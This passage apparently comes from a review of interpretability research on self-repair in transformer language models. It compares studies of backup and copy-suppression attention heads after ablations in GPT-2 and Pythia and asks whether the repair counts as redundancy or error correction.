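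The same problem affects their test on GPT-2 small. They weakened two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads, seven of which fitted the law with a negative slope. They conclude that the backups reported by earlier researchers are a released coupling. But one of the seven is the third name mover, which by definition supports the right name, so its negative slope can only mean that its support grows. Five others are known backups, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group support the right name too. "Released opposition" fits the copy-suppression head, which had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, but not the backups.

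Ahmad and colleagues are nevertheless right that the backups aren't dormant. In the intact model, the backups already make a third of the contribution they make after the ablation, and Gong and colleagues saw the backups' response grow as they removed one, two and then three name movers. Rushing and Nanda report that the same heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text. These heads seem to do one job to varying degrees. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so every response to damage must follow from connections that were already there. Whether this counts as recruitment depends partly on how the term is defined.

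The studies disagree more substantially about what the backups respond to. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that heads whose attention weights better matched the name movers' output tended to have larger slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over the ten heads. This suggests that the backups read the name movers directly. Gupta and colleagues tested direct reading in the Pythia models by deleting the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, but the backups barely changed. They responded only when the ablation affected the whole network.

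A difference between the interventions might explain this. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the two names, so at a dose of −1 the name movers still copied a name, but the wrong one. A head that responds to the absence of any copied name would therefore change little. Rushing and Nanda propose that some heads do work this way: the first head to perform a task also writes a signal that the task is done, and later heads capable of the same task then reduce their output. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports the proposal.

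This would also explain the small slopes. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, lowering the dose from 1 to 0 raises the contributions of the seven backups by about 0.3 points in total, but deleting the name movers raised the direct contribution of Gong and colleagues' eight backups by 1.11. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measured contributions differently and removed different numbers of name movers. Running both interventions on the same heads, with the same measure, would settle the question.

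### How much of this is redundancy?

In coding theory, redundancy means that the damaged pattern still contains enough information to recover the message. Normalisation isn't redundancy in this sense, because it only amplifies what is left. Released suppression isn't either, because a copy-suppression head that stops subtracting from the score of "Mary" restores at most what it had been subtracting and supplies no independent evidence that "Mary" is the answer.

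The backups are redundant because they provide a second way to produce the answer, finding the name in the text and copying it to the output themselves. In GPT-2 XL, they supply about half of the repair after ten retrieval heads are removed, and most of it after larger removals. In the Pythia models, the backup response covers the whole loss at 1B and 1.4B and about a fifth of it at the other four sizes. These shares may be too high, because the backup term includes any MLP neurons that merely oppose the answer less, which is not redundancy. They may also be too low, because the term subtracts harmful changes that may hide useful backups.

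Even the backup heads make a rather poor code. They most resemble a repetition code whose second copy is normally sent at low strength. The name movers and their backups probably depend on the same earlier heads, which detect the repeated name, so an error there would corrupt the output of both. Averaging over neurons has the same weakness when they share noise. These experiments give no evidence of parity checks or any other scheme that would protect several messages with fewer components than copying needs.

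The repair is also not very accurate. A decoder that restores a codeword recovers its original value, but the 1B model ended up with a larger lead than it had before the damage, and Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varies widely from word to word. These studies mostly measure the answer's score, which can recover even if the activations do not. McGrath and colleagues say they could not tell whether the later layer also replaces the features the ablated layer would have passed on. Comparing the whole residual stream before and after repair would test error correction more directly.

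### Calling a component unimportant

Removing all three name movers reduces GPT-2 small's lead by 11%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they play a minor role. Holding the backups at their intact outputs during the ablation triples the reduction. A small total effect therefore shows that the network can perform nearly as well without a component on these inputs, but the component may still contribute substantially in the intact network.

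Repeating an ablation with the later components frozen is a useful check, but freezing all of them leaves only the direct effect of the ablated component. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" work entirely through later heads, so they would appear to do nothing. Removing a head while freezing the later responses also puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, which may cause part of the resulting damage.

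Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, which only have to separate the important components from the rest. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so even one that loses 70% of its apparent effect to self-repair will often still stand out. The risk of misclassifying a component is greatest near the cutoff, particularly if some components there have backups and others don't. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that induction heads, and the heads that record the previous word, are not repaired, so ablations of those heads may be easier to trust.

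A result from a small model may not carry over to a large one either. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis with the retrieval heads' weights stored at 4-bit precision, a common form of compression. In the 410M model, 55% of the direct loss reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model. A developer who tested the compression only on the small model would expect the large model's retrieval heads to tolerate it much better than they do.
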